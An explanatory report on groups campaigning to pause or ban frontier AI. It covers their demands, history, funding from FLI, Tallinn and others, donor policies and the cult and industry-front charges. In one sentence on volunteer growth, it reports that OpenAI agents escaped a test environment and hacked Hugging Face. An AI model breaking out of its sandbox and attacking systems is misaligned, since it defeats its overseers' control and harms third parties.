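# Groups that campaign to slow AI development: their money, their ties to AI companies, and the charge that they are cults

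## The groups and what they demand

A few dozen nonprofit organisations campaign to pause, halt or ban the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence. Most appeared after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and most work in the United States or Britain. They aim their protests and lobbying at the AI companies, the firms that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their members' main fear is extinction risk (some writers say existential risk), the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people. They expect that danger to come mainly from superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental work, which several of the companies say they are trying to build.

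The groups are small, and they attract a good deal of suspicion for their size. Many of their funders also own, or have owned, shares in AI companies, and many of their members have friends, spouses or former colleagues there. Critics call them fronts for the industry, or an ideology, or a cult. Judging those charges takes some knowledge of who the groups are and what they ask for, and reporters often get the demands wrong. Srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, a Croatian news report of autumn 2026, described the British group Pull the Plug as fighting for a ban on AI. On its own website, in Pull the Plug's *About Us*, the group denies being anti-AI and asks the government for citizens' assemblies. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* drew complaints from PauseAI supporters over the same label in November 2025, and the editors amended it.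 (Transformer is a newsletter that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of work on AI risk, mainly pays for; the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups described below, funds its publisher.)

In this report, a campaign group is an organisation whose main demand is a pause, halt or ban on developing the most powerful AI. A regulation group wants binding rules for AI but does not demand a halt.

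### Pause, ban and regulation

The demand for a temporary pause goes back to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 1,000 technology leaders and experts signed it, including Elon Musk (Morgan, 2026, *Inside the AI resistance*). No company stopped. On the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore* page, Elmore, an evolutionary biologist, recalls seeing in the letter a way to act that nobody was trying, and founding PauseAI US in response.

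PauseAI, a network of protest groups, set a condition for ending the pause instead of a six-month limit. Its October 2024 proposal (PauseAI, 2024) asked for a treaty among all UN member states to stop the training of general systems beyond GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The limit would apply to models that have more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, or are likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve large training runs, and inspectors could track chips, monitor energy use and visit data centres. The treaty would exempt narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

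PauseAI's "temporary" pause could be permanent. The alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, may have no solution, and PauseAI wrote that in that case nobody should ever train such systems. The pause would also become harder to maintain each year as better chips and algorithms made training cheaper. PauseAI expected that somebody could eventually train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, and suggested considering limits on the publication of training algorithms and on advances in computer hardware. Those limits would extend a measure aimed at a few companies to published research and ordinary computers. The companies passed the GPT-4 threshold long ago, and PauseAI now refers more loosely to "the most powerful general AI systems".

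A ban on superintelligence would apply to a kind of system, rather than being set by a date or a size. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The institute described the signatories as "a stunningly broad coalition" of AI researchers, faith leaders, policymakers, national security staff and actors. Present-day chatbots would remain legal under such a ban, which makes it easier to sign than a pause. But the ban depends on how superintelligence is defined. The London campaign group ControlAI defines it on its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation, and nobody can test a system against that definition before building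 it.

Enforcing a ban would therefore make it more like a pause, since regulators would have to stop large training runs well before they produced the forbidden result. Scher (2025) reaches the same conclusion in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk that builds on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The treaty it describes would set up an international body to monitor AI development, ban large-scale training and restrict research. Scher concedes that inspectors would struggle to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. Stop AI, a Californian group, goes furthest and wants a permanent international ban that also covers artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as humans at most mental tasks.

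Under regulation without a halt, companies keep building AI but must follow rules on matters such as testing, reporting and liability for harm. Campaign groups often want these rules too. PauseAI UK campaigns for an AI liability bill, and *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders*, a recruiting notice, lists federal and state safeguards alongside the global treaty. ControlAI counts more than 125 UK lawmakers as supporters of its campaign, but the statement they signed warns of extinction risk and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, so their signatures don't show support for prohibition.

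### Effective altruists and rationalists

Many of the people in these groups, and more of the people around them, come from two overlapping communities. One is effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. It took shape around 2010 among philosophers at Oxford, including William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and its followers first became known for giving a fixed share of their income to cheap, well-tested health programmes in poor countries. Many of them came to focus on AI by the same reasoning. If extinction would cost the lives of everyone now living and everyone who might have lived later, then even a slight reduction in its probability can outweigh a great deal of ordinary charity. That argument depends on a probability that nobody can measure and on how much weight to give people not yet born, and effective altruists disagree about both.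 The movement is a main source of money and staff for work on AI risk, and some of its members took jobs at AI companies, hoping to make them safer.

The rationalists are a community centred on the internet forum LessWrong and the San Francisco Bay Area. It grew up around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who from 2006 wrote about how people reason badly and how they might do better, such as by attaching probabilities to their beliefs and revising them as evidence comes in. He also wrote extensively about AI, and readers drawn by one subject often took up the other, so rationalists were arguing over extinction by AI years before most computer scientists would discuss it. Rationalists focus on how to think and effective altruists on what to do with their time and money, but plenty of people belong to both groups.

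The campaign groups recruit from effective altruism and AI safety circles. PauseAI's *National groups*, a guide to starting a national branch, advises looking for members in both. Elmore spent years organising effective altruists at Harvard. But relations have soured. According to Transformer, Elmore has become increasingly critical of both the movement and established AI safety work, and ControlAI devotes more than 500 words of its strategy document to criticising Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025). In February 2025 a Stop AI protester climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the speaker, who chairs a trust that oversees Anthropic, a murderer. The philosopher Émile Torres, one of effective altruism's fiercest critics, appeared on the first episode of Stop AI's podcast. A common origin explains some of these groups much better than others.

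### The campaign groups

Yudkowsky founded the oldest of the organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AI. It was then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He soon came to think that AI might endanger humanity, and from 2005 the institute worked on that danger. For most of the next two decades it did research, much of it mathematical, on how to design an advanced AI that stays friendly to people. By 2023 its leaders had concluded that human extinction was the default result of further development. In January 2024 they announced that policy and public communication now came first, and they called for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case to general readers in their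 September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI, which is based in Berkeley, California, does not organise street protests, but its researchers draft treaty terms that other groups borrow.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others set up in 2014. Its executive director is Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. FLI makes research grants and lobbies governments, and it campaigned against autonomous weapons before making general AI its main focus. It typically campaigns through open letters and joint statements signed by famous people. It asked for a six-month stop in the 2023 letter and a prohibition in the 2025 statement.

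Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job as chief executive on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, two months after the letter. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The central body, PauseAI Global, has been a Dutch foundation since February 2024. PauseAI's *Legal Information* lists an unpaid board chaired by Meindertsma. Maxime Fournes, a mathematician and former deep-learning engineer, is now chief executive. The network covers 17 countries. Its members hold rallies, hand out flyers, write to politicians and train volunteers. Its code of conduct forbids violence and requires members to obey the law.

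The British and American groups both use the PauseAI name, but on different terms. PauseAI UK belongs to a federation in which PauseAI Global starts national chapters and then expects them to raise their own money. Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher who suspended an Oxford doctorate to run PauseAI UK, had almost no help at first. The group's own review, *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), puts its total costs at about £100,000 a year. With that money it held a training conference for about 60 volunteers, persuaded 63 UK politicians to back a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, and helped to bring about a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025. The review sets out two routes to a pause. In one, 10,000 dedicated volunteers lobby MPs as relentlessly as the American sugar industry lobbies Congress. In the other, a serious but survivable AI disaster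 frightens millions of people, and PauseAI is ready to organise a march. Both routes assume that AI progress will bring in members, so the group puts more effort into signing up worried people than into persuading everyone else.

PauseAI US, which Elmore leads, operates independently of the federation and collaborates with it only informally. On its fundraising page, PauseAI US reports more than 50 local groups in 25 states, 194 meetings with lawmakers and over 5,000 calls and emails to their offices. These figures show that the organisation is active well beyond San Francisco, but not whether any lawmaker changed a vote.

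Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI in 2023 as an offshoot of Conjecture, Connor Leahy's AI start-up. Transformer calls it the most professionalised of the activist groups. It stages no demonstrations, though it hired a blimp to fly over the international AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted that year. Its staff mainly brief politicians, but they also advertise, help journalists and video makers with material, and provide tools for people to write to their representatives. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024. It also claims the support of more than 30 Canadian lawmakers, in addition to those in Britain.

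Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 because they wanted to block doors and PauseAI, through which they had met, did not allow illegal protest. The group is based in Oakland, California. Its members have chained shut and blocked the entrances of OpenAI's offices. Some have faced arrest and trial, and members welcomed the trial as a chance to put extinction risk before a jury. Reichstadter left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, and the next month began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic as an individual. Members then elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, who wanted fewer slogans about everyone dying. That November, Kirchner broke with the group in a violent dispute and disappeared. Wynd Kaufmyn, a member of the leadership council, told Morgan, "We don't want the message to be all doom," and said the group now talks about surveillance, autonomous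 weapons and job losses alongside extinction.

The quarrel over tactics hurt both groups because the press covers them together. PauseAI had organised a protest with Kirchner in 2024, and after the episode PauseAI US stressed that it had not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI was founded. Mauro Lubrano, a scholar of anti-technology extremism, warned in Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) that it is easy to conflate groups that want to destroy technology by force with groups that want a pause or regulation. Stop AI professes non-violence. It differs from PauseAI in using civil disobedience and seeking a permanent ban.

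Pull the Plug brought in people from outside the AI safety world. Its British founders are Frieda Lurken, who earlier helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* dates the group to the end of 2025. A Guardian report of October 2026, reposted by the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva, says it launched in January and has about 300 members, mostly aged 20 to 40, and an anonymous funder in the AI industry. Its members disrupt events. That autumn, four of them met in a London bar to plan, then went to a hotel where an Nvidia executive was due to address a dinner. Two unfurled a banner and shouted while a third filmed for Instagram. Fournes, of PauseAI, calls such direct action "extremely counterproductive", saying it lets the companies portray their opponents as criminals.

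Pull the Plug differs from the other groups more in its demand than in its methods. It wants binding citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people hear experts and then decide how Britain develops and uses AI. Because an assembly might not vote for a halt, Pull the Plug is strictly not a campaign group in the sense defined above, though it marches with those groups and its banners give the impression that it is one. Evitable is also hard to classify, because its mission doesn't commit it to any particular law. David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, launched it in late 2025 to "inform and organize the public to confront societal-scale risks of AI".

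### Regulation groups and legal forms

The regulation groups often share the campaign groups' worries and are easily mistaken for them. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research and advocacy organisation led by Dan Hendrycks, published a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, which was easy because it contained no demand. Encode, which Sneha Revanur founded as a teenager, and the center's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Americans for Responsible Innovation, led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, lobbies in Washington, and the Alliance for Secure AI, led by the Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser, has influence with conservatives.

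In the United States, these groups can be charities or lobbying nonprofits, and some organisations run one of each. A charity, called a 501(c)(3) after the section of the tax code, offers donors a tax deduction, but it may lobby only within limits and may not take sides in elections. A lobbying nonprofit, or 501(c)(4), may lobby without limit and take some part in elections, but its donors get no deduction and usually need not appear in public records. PauseAI US is a charity. HIC, which Vael Gates founded in January 2026 to build a grassroots movement before the 2028 election, combines both forms.

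### From an open letter to street marches

The pause letter came out in March 2023, and PauseAI was founded that May. Stop AI split off from PauseAI in 2024, and the Statement on Superintelligence followed in October 2025. In 2026 the groups began to attract people who had never heard of AI alignment.

On 28 February 2026 PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug marched together past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The organisers demanded that the companies' chief executives publicly support a pause, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already done in principle (PauseAI, 2026). Transformer found people in the crowd with other concerns, including illustrators angry about the use of their work and opponents of data centres. It also reported that one speaker, who had beaten Apple in court, barely mentioned AI. Transformer estimated 300 people at the peak, while Pull the Plug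 claimed 500 over the day, including the discussion afterwards. PauseAI UK said the two groups turned out in equal numbers.

The following month some forty organisations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is about keeping humans in charge of AI. They included FLI, ControlAI, PauseAI, Evitable and the Alliance for Secure AI, as well as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. An endorsement takes little commitment, and a teachers' union that endorses a declaration has not joined a campaign for a halt. Still, the range of endorsers is evidence against the view that the groups are a closed circle of Bay Area friends.

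Growth sped up in late summer. PauseAI's weekly volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 after news broke that OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face, according to the Guardian report on Formosa Deportiva. They reached 681 in the September week when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a warning that superintelligence could kill everyone. The doubling implies about 50 sign-ups a week beforehand, so the peak was more than thirteen times the usual rate. The rise over the two months was fourfold, according to the report, so the September figure was a spike. A sign-up is only a completed web form, and the figures come from PauseAI, which benefits from them.

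PauseAI UK estimates that its protests double in size about every seven months. At that rate, the 300 people who marched in February would grow to roughly 700 by late November. PauseAI UK marched again on 21 November, this time under its own name, and ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) puts the turnout at roughly 1,000, which is ahead of the trend. The gap would be wider if Pull the Plug's share of the February crowd were excluded. However, Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* gives the turnout only as "hundreds", so the margin is uncertain.

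Two weeks later, on 5 December, Pull the Plug held its own march from the BBC to Downing Street. News' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that hundreds of people took part, with support from Amnesty International, the Good Law Project and Black Lives Matter UK. A spokesman, Ioan Marc Jones, asked for "people-led regulation". The marchers also wanted a pause in the building of data centres.

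## What accounts and grant records show about who pays

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is by far the richest of the campaign groups and publishes the fullest accounts. FLI's *Finances* gives audited spending of $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other organisations. Most of the rest paid for its own staff, consultants, events and publicity. Media and outreach cost $5.8 million, more than the payroll. An earlier edition puts total spending in 2024 at about $17 million, roughly half of it grants, so FLI's spending on its own work more than doubled in a year.

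FLI refuses money from governments, Big Tech and any company trying to build artificial general intelligence. It names Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI as examples, although Musk paid for its first research grants soon after it was founded. The rule applies to companies, so individuals who own shares in them can still donate and sit on the board. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic and a past donor to FLI, has been one of FLI's five directors since the beginning. In a 2024 statement, FLI said that its donors do not influence its positions, with Tallinn as the exception. It now describes him as one director among five, under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others.

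### Vitalik Buterin's gift

Most of FLI's wealth comes from a single gift, which began as a marketing stunt. The developers of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent large quantities of it unasked to Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, hoping that his name among the holders would attract buyers. During the 2021 boom in joke cryptocurrencies, his tokens reached a paper value of more than $1 billion. According to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin explains $500M SHIB donation, distances himself from AI safety lobbying* (2026), a repost of a crypto.news report, Buterin thought the boom was a bubble and hurried to get rid of the tokens. He sold some, then gave about half of the rest to an Indian Covid relief fund and the other half to FLI.

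Buterin expected the recipients to raise $25 million at most, because the market was too thin to absorb a big sale. Instead, in his words (also carried by MEXC), "they managed to cash out something like $500M". He could have meant FLI alone or both recipients together, but FLI's tax filings suggest he meant FLI alone. Its revenue rose from $482,479 in 2020 to $549.5 million in 2021, according to *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile by the conservative watchdog InfluenceWatch. InfluenceWatch values the gift at $665.8 million, presumably the tokens' paper value before FLI sold them.

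Very little of that money is still on FLI's balance sheet. The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* for 2022 and 2023 show net assets falling from $537.1 million to $11.6 million during 2022. That year FLI lost $150.8 million on its investments and granted $372.7 million to charitable organisations. At the end of 2023 its total assets were under $1.8 million. Yet in 2025 it spent $46.2 million, did little fundraising, and covered the shortfall from what it calls "our funds functioning as an endowment".

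Most likely, much of the $372.7 million went to affiliated bodies that hold it for purposes FLI supports. The 2023 accounts, unlike those for 2022, include small debts to and from "related parties". They also put donations for 2023 at $4,874,714, while InfluenceWatch, citing FLI's entry in the EU's lobbying register, gives its income that year as $624,714. The difference is exactly $4.25 million, which looks like a transfer from one of the affiliated bodies. *Future of Life Institute*, a profile in Kindora's database of grant-makers, lists a grant of $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation, apparently one of these bodies. Kindora dates the grant to 2025, which cannot be right, because FLI's audited grants for that year came to a sixth of that sum. Only the 2022 total is large enough to include it.

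Buterin now objects to how FLI uses the money. In a post on X in March 2026, he said that FLI had turned towards cultural and political advocacy for AI regulation, and he warned that coordinated, well-funded political campaigns can easily backfire. He prefers to fund open-source technology that helps people withstand disasters, such as secure hardware and pandemic detection. He also feared that AI safety would lose credibility worldwide if people associated it with particular companies or countries trying to dominate the technology.

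Buterin's complaint had no obvious effect on FLI's budget. He attached no conditions to the gift and has no role in FLI's decisions, and his public disagreement is better evidence of that than FLI's own assurance. Because of the endowment, FLI also doesn't depend on most other donors. In 2024 it took in $85,000 from individual and new donors, about half of one per cent of what it spent. It doesn't have to please AI companies or the public to survive, since it could carry on for years if every small donor left.

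### PauseAI and its national groups

PauseAI received about €715,000 between 2023 and December 2025, according to its own donor list. That is less than a sixth of what FLI spent on media and outreach in 2025 alone. PauseAI spends the money on staff, events, online advertising, volunteer stipends and microgrants for members' own projects. Under its published rules, its Dutch foundation may keep no more capital than its planned activities reasonably require, so it can't build up an endowment like FLI's. Its first financial year ran for almost two years, to the end of 2025, and PauseAI promised an annual report within six months of that date.

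About €423,000 of the €715,000 that PauseAI had ever received, or 59%, came from FLI. The same sum equals about 2% of the grants FLI made in 2025 alone. Critics can cite the first percentage to show that PauseAI depended on FLI, and defenders can cite the second to show that FLI does more than sponsor street protest. If FLI had withdrawn its funding, PauseAI would have lost most of its income, with little effect on FLI. This gave FLI potential leverage over PauseAI, but the accounts can't show whether FLI ever used it.

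FLI's 59% share of PauseAI's lifetime income is also out of date. In its 2026 main round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant process that Tallinn mainly finances, allotted PauseAI Global $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune also funds Coefficient Giving. Tallinn gave another $38,000 for the German branch. At the exchange rate of late 2025, the three grants total about €1.3 million, nearly twice PauseAI's income in all previous years. If no one else gave anything in 2026, FLI's share of the lifetime total would fall to about a fifth, and Tallinn and Moskovitz would account for almost two-thirds.

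Judged by its funders' investments, PauseAI was less exposed to AI investors in 2025 than it is now, which bears on the charge that AI money is behind the protests. FLI, its previous main funder, made its grants from an endowment built mainly on a cryptocurrency windfall. The new money comes from two men who have invested in Anthropic, one of whom, Tallinn, also sits on FLI's board.

PauseAI US raises its own money, and few details of its funding are public. The clearest record is the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *PauseAI US* (2026), published in May, which describes a $200,000 grant to raise public awareness and build community engagement. FLI funds much more than protest groups. Its *Bureau of Investigative Journalism* (2026), published two months later, describes a $487,000 grant for reporting on AI's threats to society and on the ties between technology companies and governments.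 FLI says it has no editorial control over that reporting.

PauseAI UK is poorer still. In an appeal on Manifund, a public fundraising site, it said it had enough money for about three months at its lowest level of spending and had raised around £13,000 from individuals and members in the previous two months. At that rate it would raise £78,000 a year, against costs of about £100,000. A group this short of money finds it hard to turn down a large donation, and PauseAI UK has found that much of the money on offer comes only on condition that the donor is not named publicly.

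PauseAI UK decided to accept such gifts if it knows who the donor is. Its policy lists motives that a suspicious outsider might fear. An investor in one AI company might pay protesters to target a rival. Someone betting on a fall in AI shares might want a pause, and someone betting on a rise might want campaigners to advertise how powerful the products are. A company might hope for regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to suit the firms they are supposed to restrain. PauseAI UK collects basic details from anyone who gives more than £1,000. Above £10,000, it also asks where the money came from, whether the donor is acting for someone else, and whether the donor has major financial interests in AI. The board then approves or rejects the gift. PauseAI UK treats a recommendation from a major adviser to wealthy donors like a gift from that adviser.

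PauseAI UK accepts donors who have a stake in AI, but it worries about holdings that might push it towards a particular strategy, such as targeting Anthropic and leaving OpenAI alone. It promises to return any gift whose donor tries to steer it. It also accepts money from employees of AI companies, some of whom want anonymity because they fear retaliation at work. These rules are sensible and help the group resist donors' influence, but they give less assurance to outsiders, who have to trust a four-member board that includes the director, Joseph Miller, whose salary the donations help to pay. PauseAI UK admits that taking money from anonymous supporters is embarrassing when it is campaigning to make a pause respectable.

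### Pull the Plug, MIRI and ControlAI

The anonymous gift from the AI industry to Pull the Plug doesn't establish whether the industry controls the group. Critics can read it as proof of control, but it fits at least as well with the kind of donor PauseAI UK describes, an employee who is frightened by the work and afraid of their employer. The donor's name, their shareholdings and any conditions attached to the money might show which explanation is right.

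The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has had large donors for much longer, and cryptocurrency helped here too. In May 2021 it announced a gift worth about $15.6 million from an anonymous supporter, then the largest in its history, and another of about $4.4 million from Buterin. MIRI was still a research institute then and had not yet turned to campaigning. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists the largest grant on record since that change, a recommended $1,607,000 of Tallinn's money. MIRI had received $215,000 of that in advance. The other $1,392,000 was a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only as other people give.

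ControlAI's funding is the hardest to trace among the larger groups. Its American arm is a lobbying nonprofit and its British one a nonprofit company without charitable status, so neither has to publish its donors. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, the 2026 fundraising plan by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, names no funder and gives no current budget. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) They invite gifts of $100,000 or more and explain that ControlAI is not set up to take smaller ones. The team had fewer than 15 people in 2025. Discussing the plan, one of them remarked that ControlAI could grow roughly a hundredfold. If that referred to the largest budgets in the plan, $500 million to $1 billion, then ControlAI spends $5 million to $10 million a year, but this is a guess from a passing remark.

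ControlAI is seeking $50 million a year for its plan, a figure it calls very rough and says could be anything from $30 million to $80 million. The group would hire about 18 people to brief members of Congress and about six for state legislatures, and match its British operation in every other G7 country and in the EU's institutions. It would also spend $16 million on advertising, which at typical YouTube prices buys between 700 million and 5.3 billion showings, and it reckons people need to see a message seven to ten times to remember it. ControlAI hopes to increase its mailing list from 180,000 people to 2 million within a year, because about 2% of subscribers act when it asks them to write to a lawmaker.

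In return, the proposal offers a 10% chance of an international ban on superintelligence, or about 30% for $500 million a year. According to a footnote, these probabilities come "mostly by gut feeling". The footnote also lists six conditions for success. ControlAI must keep a healthy culture while growing very fast. Its cost estimates must hold. Its approach must work at the larger scale, and donors must keep giving if one year is not enough. Superintelligence must become a top-ten issue in the United States and two or three other major countries. Governments must act on a correct understanding of the danger. The United States and China must both join the ban, or the countries that do join must be strong enough to deter the rest.

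If all six steps must go well, an overall chance of 10% requires an average chance of about 68% at each step, given success at the steps before. If each step had a 50% chance, the overall chance would be 1.6%. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and 68% seems high for steps such as the last.

The plan first appeared on LessWrong as *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a title its writers changed after it annoyed readers who liked the rest. One reader said that a headline forecast based on gut feeling carried little information unless the forecasters had a record of accuracy. Another asked why the answer was 30% and not 3% or 0.3%. The writers replied that two of them had guessed separately and reached similar numbers. Those guesses are not independent evidence, since the two share a plan, an employer and presumably much of the same information. One of them had tried multiplying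 the probabilities of the steps but worried that adding more steps would push the answer down arbitrarily, so he or she returned to an intuitive estimate, which the exercise had already lowered a little.

Another objection in that thread concerns the purpose of the money. One commenter argued that warnings about dangerous AI led Musk to help start OpenAI, and that politicians who learn AI could be a superweapon may race to build it. If so, a bigger budget for such warnings would make things worse. The authors replied that the founders of AI companies were entrepreneurs and researchers doing what such people usually do, whereas democratic governments spread decisions among many people and so tend towards caution.

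*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza) compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Two members of Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, wrote it. They declare the conflict of interest and let ControlAI comment on the draft. ControlAI started with no contacts and won 125 parliamentary signatures in sixteen months with about three full-time staff, while the climate campaign Zero Hour took about five and a half years to win 246. The paper counts staff and signatures but not budgets, so it cannot support its conclusion that funding ControlAI is among the most cost-effective choices available to people worried about extinction.

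### The large funders

Most of the money for AI safety passes through a few grant-makers, of which Coefficient Giving is the biggest. It committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the 2025 figure at about $400 million, spread over 226 grants. The bulletin adds up published grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds, and the totals probably differ because they include different categories.

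Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises rich people on their giving. It designs a strategy for each client and recommends grants, but the client decides which to make. It directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice the 2024 figure. The bulletin's estimate for 2026 is about $350 million, which is twice the rise in Longview's published running total over the first half of the year.

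The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is smaller but matters more to the campaign groups. It started in 2019 with about $2 million that originally came from Tallinn. It calls itself a "virtual fund" because it mainly organises applications and evaluations, while the donors make the grants. Applicants first ask for a small advance, called a Speculation Grant, which guarantees them a place in the main round. Outside evaluators, called recommenders, then study the applications. In 2025 there were twelve, with six on the main track and three each on the fairness and freedom tracks.

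SFF calls the next stage the S-Process, short for simulation process. Each recommender estimates how much good each extra dollar would do for each applicant and enters the estimates into software. For example, a recommender might think that the first $200,000 for a protest group would do more good than any other grant, but that further money would do little. With an imaginary budget, that recommender would give the group $200,000 and then move on to the next best use. The funder enters similar estimates for the recommenders, showing how much money to entrust to each. The software simulates many such delegations, the recommenders discuss the results and revise their numbers, and the funder makes the final adjustments. In 2025 an average of all the recommenders also counted as an artificial recommender.

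An applicant in this system doesn't need a majority, only one or two recommenders who strongly favor it, which helps groups that divide opinion. MIRI's 2025 grant is a good example. The freedom track recommended $1,561,000, or 97% of the total, and the main track recommended the other $46,000. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, were among the six main-track recommenders, but neither sat on the freedom track, so they didn't vote MIRI most of its money. They could still have influenced the decision, since recommenders discuss applications with one another.

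SFF allotted $63.6 million in the main round of 2026 alone, compared with the bulletin's forecast of about $30 million for the whole year, partly because Moskovitz had joined Tallinn as a funder. Tallinn's $1,017,000 for PauseAI Global was his fourth-largest outright grant in the round, excluding matching pledges. The grant is consistent with his published priorities, which include speed limits for AI, liability laws and off-switches.

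| Funder | Grants in 2025 | Expected or announced for 2026 | Grants to campaign groups on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | about $400m for AI safety | over $1bn | FLI, $1.9m in all, the last labelled 2020 |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60m | about $350m | no public list of clients' gifts |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.3m recommended | $63.6m in the main round | MIRI, $1.6m (2025); PauseAI, $1.5m (2026) |
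| Future of Life Institute | $26.7m for all causes | not announced | PauseAI, about €423,000; PauseAI US, $200,000 |

### How much reaches campaigns for a halt

The funding in the bulletin's table adds up to about $554 million for 2025. The only substantial payment to a campaign group that is easy to identify in that year's records is $1.6 million to MIRI, or 0.3% of the total. Undisclosed gifts would raise that share, but not by much. It would be about 2% even if ControlAI spent $10 million in 2025, the top of the guess above, and all of it came from these funders. SFF gives campaign groups a larger share than the other funders do, with 4.7% of its 2025 recommendations going to MIRI and 2.4% of its 2026 main round going to PauseAI.

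The bulletin's table omits FLI, which is also a campaign group and spent $19.5 million on its own work in 2025, far more than the other campaign groups seem to have spent together. Some of that money paid for causes other than a halt. Counting all of it anyway, and adding FLI's total spending to the bulletin's $554 million, raises the campaigns' share to about 5%. Campaigns for a halt therefore get roughly 1% to 5% of the money, most of it from Buterin's endowment rather than from the grant-makers who support the rest of the field.

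The other 95 or more go overwhelmingly to research and testing. Coefficient Giving's own examples are a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving; more than $70 million over two years for the laboratory Redwood Research; and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Regulation groups get a small share. In its 2025 round, SFF gave the Center for AI Safety, its lobbying arm and Encode a combined $1,577,000, almost exactly what it gave MIRI. So campaigns for a halt get no less money than campaigns for rules at SFF, but they get much less at Coefficient Giving, whose budget is more than ten times larger.

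### Why the biggest funder stayed away

Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance and policy grants at the organization formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave a personal account of the disagreement in *lukeprog's quick takes*. Since 2010 his inside view had been that if anyone built superintelligence under anything like present conditions, everyone would probably die or lose control of the future. He thought people who believed Yudkowsky's thesis should argue it loudly and often, and he called the lack of political will the greatest barrier to action. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about how confident anyone can be about technologies that nobody yet understands.

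But Muehlhauser wrote that public argument can achieve only so much while the evidence for the risk is unclear and AI failures have killed few people. He credited dozens of people working for years behind the scenes with most of the concrete progress, such as the network of government AI safety institutes, the European code of practice for general-purpose models, the companies' own safety policies and the export controls on chips. A funder who accepts this account will naturally pay for researchers and policy specialists. A campaigner would reply that working behind the scenes has limits, since none of those measures has stopped a company from training a larger model.

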